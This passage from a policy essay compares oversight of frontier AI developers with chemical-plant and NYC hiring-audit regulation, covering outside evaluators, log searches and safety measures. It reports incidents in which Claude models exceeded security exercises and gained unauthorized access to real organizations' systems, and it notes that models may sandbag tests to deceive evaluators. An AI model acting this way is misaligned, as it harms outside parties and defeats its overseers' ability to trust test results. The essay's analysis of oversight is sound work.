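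Cotra (2026), who works with METR, thinks the bigger problem is that there is not yet much to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she writes that companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the company.

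If she is right, hiring more reviewers would not be enough. The metallurgists at Richmond knew that low-silicon steel corrodes faster, and a better-informed county engineer could have asked about it. AI reviewers don't yet have comparable knowledge of how a dangerous model behaves before it does damage.

### Government reviewers

The Code requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with two exceptions. One is for models that are "similarly safe or safer". The other applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The developer may then proceed, as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account. Few groups in the field are qualified, so a developer might easily meet the second exception.

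In other respects the Code protects outside evaluators better than Anthropic's October arrangement with METR did. Evaluators who test a model after its release can publish their findings, and the developer normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators must also be financially independent of the developer. These terms cover tests of a model and would not automatically apply to a review of a company's report.

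The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the government bodies. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and seek access to the source code. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the office had about 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators, but only some worked on the safety of advanced models.

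Britain's AI Security Institute had roughly 100 technical staff in the same year, which gave it more testing expertise than the body with the most legal power, but it depended on developers' cooperation and could not block a release. The US institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, also tested models under voluntary agreements.

The number of companies is less of a problem for AI regulators than it was for chemical inspectors. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. With even a few dozen specialists, a regulator could assign several to each developer, whereas EPA's Region 9 had one inspector for about 190 plants. Recruiting those specialists will probably be harder, since AI companies want the same people and can pay them more. Enforcement may also start gently,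 as the FAR.AI talk predicted that the AI Office would phase it in because companies cannot change their practices immediately.

### New York's hiring audits

The longest record of compliance with an AI rule of this type comes from New York City. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. They must have the tool independently audited for bias within the year before they use it, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

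The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20 and 12 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.6. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The employer must publish the 0.6, but Local Law 144 does not require it to fix the tool or stop using it. Other laws still forbid discrimination, so a rejected applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit.

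The employer also decides whether the law applies. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, so an employer can conclude that its recruiters make the real decisions and that it needs no audit. Similarly, Chevron's team never found that better steel was infeasible, and so avoided explaining why it had not chosen it.

Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites and job listings of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law. They called this "null compliance".

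Nearly all the audits researchers found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results may also have stopped using them or decided that they did not need to publish. A reader who sees only the posted audits cannot tell these explanations apart, much as New Jersey's register could not show what had happened to plants that left it.

In *Auditing Work*, Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the new audits. They found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, software vendors and employers had largely settled these points themselves, as Edelman described employers doing under vague civil rights law.

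The state comptroller, New York's chief financial auditor, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases that the department had missed. The two reviews reached very different results, but we cannot tell from these figures what share of companies broke the law, because the 17 cases were only potential violations and one company might account for several.

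DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records, little proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of bias audits. The department had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI, and job applicants could not help much because many did not know that software was screening them. The city agreed to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations, so enforcement may have improved since.

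This is strong evidence that a duty to audit can fail when the regulated firm decides whether the duty applies and the regulator waits for complaints. It is weaker evidence about the largest AI developers, which are few and well known and cannot plausibly deny that they build AI models. New York also differs from Richmond because its paperwork was often missing, whereas Chevron had completed the checklist but left out what mattered.

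Frontier developers are more likely to repeat the failure at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Anthropic's 186 pages are far more detailed than Chevron's nine, but METR still found that important conclusions lacked adequate support. There is some evidence that safety concerns affect decisions. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, though they did so after a wave of incidents. The written assessments should be judged by whether one ever delays a model before anything has gone wrong.

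### Tests, old versions and logs

Outsiders can test an AI model far more directly than a chemical plant, because they can run the model on the same task as often as they can afford. They cannot release chlorine from a railcar dozens of times to see how far it travels. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

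A failure that happens in about one in five runs is quick to find, but one that happens once in a thousand is much harder. An evaluator who did 43 runs would have only about a 4 percent chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. Those runs might take days or weeks, whereas New Jersey would have to wait decades for enough accidents to judge its rule.

The tests were not harmless. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice at the time, but has since stopped doing so. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards it puts on its generally released models, which makes the result more useful in one respect, because it measures the model's behaviour without them. Similarly, the Code says outside evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and developers must report how the risks with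 safeguards in place compare with the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. A regulator could therefore see how much a developer relies on its safeguards, which Contra Costa's auditors could not learn from a checklist.

Testing works best for abilities, because a model that solves a hard problem clearly can solve it. But unlike a chemical such as chlorine, a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. The Code tells evaluators to use methods that reduce the risk that a model will deceive them, for example by deliberately performing badly.

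Developers can also keep old versions and run them beside new ones, whereas a chemical plant has usually dismantled its old equipment before anyone wants to make the comparison. In the earlier example, an evaluator who gave the original reference model and the tenth release the same test would see the 20-point rise at once. The Code requires developers to report how scores compare across versions and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

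Logs help after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because the search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It discovered the omitted transcripts in August while preparing material for METR.

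Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic could examine months of past behaviour once it knew what to look for, whereas Chevron could not have measured in 2012 how thick its pipe had been in 2007.

The fourth case also shows that a reviewer without legal power can be useful. METR's request for transcripts led Anthropic to a mistake that its own search had missed. But Anthropic holds the logs, and it used its own model to read them. The eleven-month gap in its classifier shows that records don't help until someone checks them. The Code requires developers to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, which makes later checks possible.

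### Models that change quickly and measures without a ranking

METR published its November review 113 days after the date of the models it covered. That is fast for a detailed investigation, but developers can release several models in that time. Anthropic's February report concerned Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable models, and by early August the British institute had published its findings on Mythos 5. When a chemical inspector reads a three-year-old study, the reactor is usually still the same, but an AI company may replace a model just as the reviewer finishes.

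Faster reviews would help only up to a point, because a developer can change a model's instructions, tools or permissions in an afternoon, while the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Reviewers could instead focus on things that change less often, such as how the company trains and monitors its models. Evaluators embedded in the company could do this better than visiting ones, provided the company could not remove them for findings it disliked.

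AI also lacks an agreed ranking of safety measures. The Code gives eight examples of safety mitigations without putting any ahead of the others, although Article 9 of the AI Act favours eliminating risks by design in high-risk systems. A rough version of the chemical ranking might treat four of the Code's examples like this:

| Measure | What remains if it fails | Nearest chemical kind |
|---|---|---|
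| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Perhaps little, if the model never acquired the skill | Inherent |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | The skill itself, which an attacker may be able to reach | Debatable |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of the model | The skill, and any willingness to use it | Active |
| Giving access only to vetted users | The skill, in more people's hands than intended | Procedural |

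Engineers could reasonably dispute every row. A model trained without the removed data might still work out a dangerous method from harmless material, or find the missing information online. Removing data can also damage useful abilities, such as helping doctors study a disease. Training a model to refuse changes the model itself, so a developer could call it inherent, but someone with access to the parameters may be able to train the refusals away.

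The boundaries between the chemical categories are also unclear, but EPA can still use the categories to require operators to consider removing a hazard before they consider building a wall. The Code requires only that safety mitigations be "appropriate" and robust enough. One developer could remove a dangerous skill from its model, another could keep the skill and add a filter, and both could meet that standard. A reviewer who preferred removal would have no agreed rule to cite.
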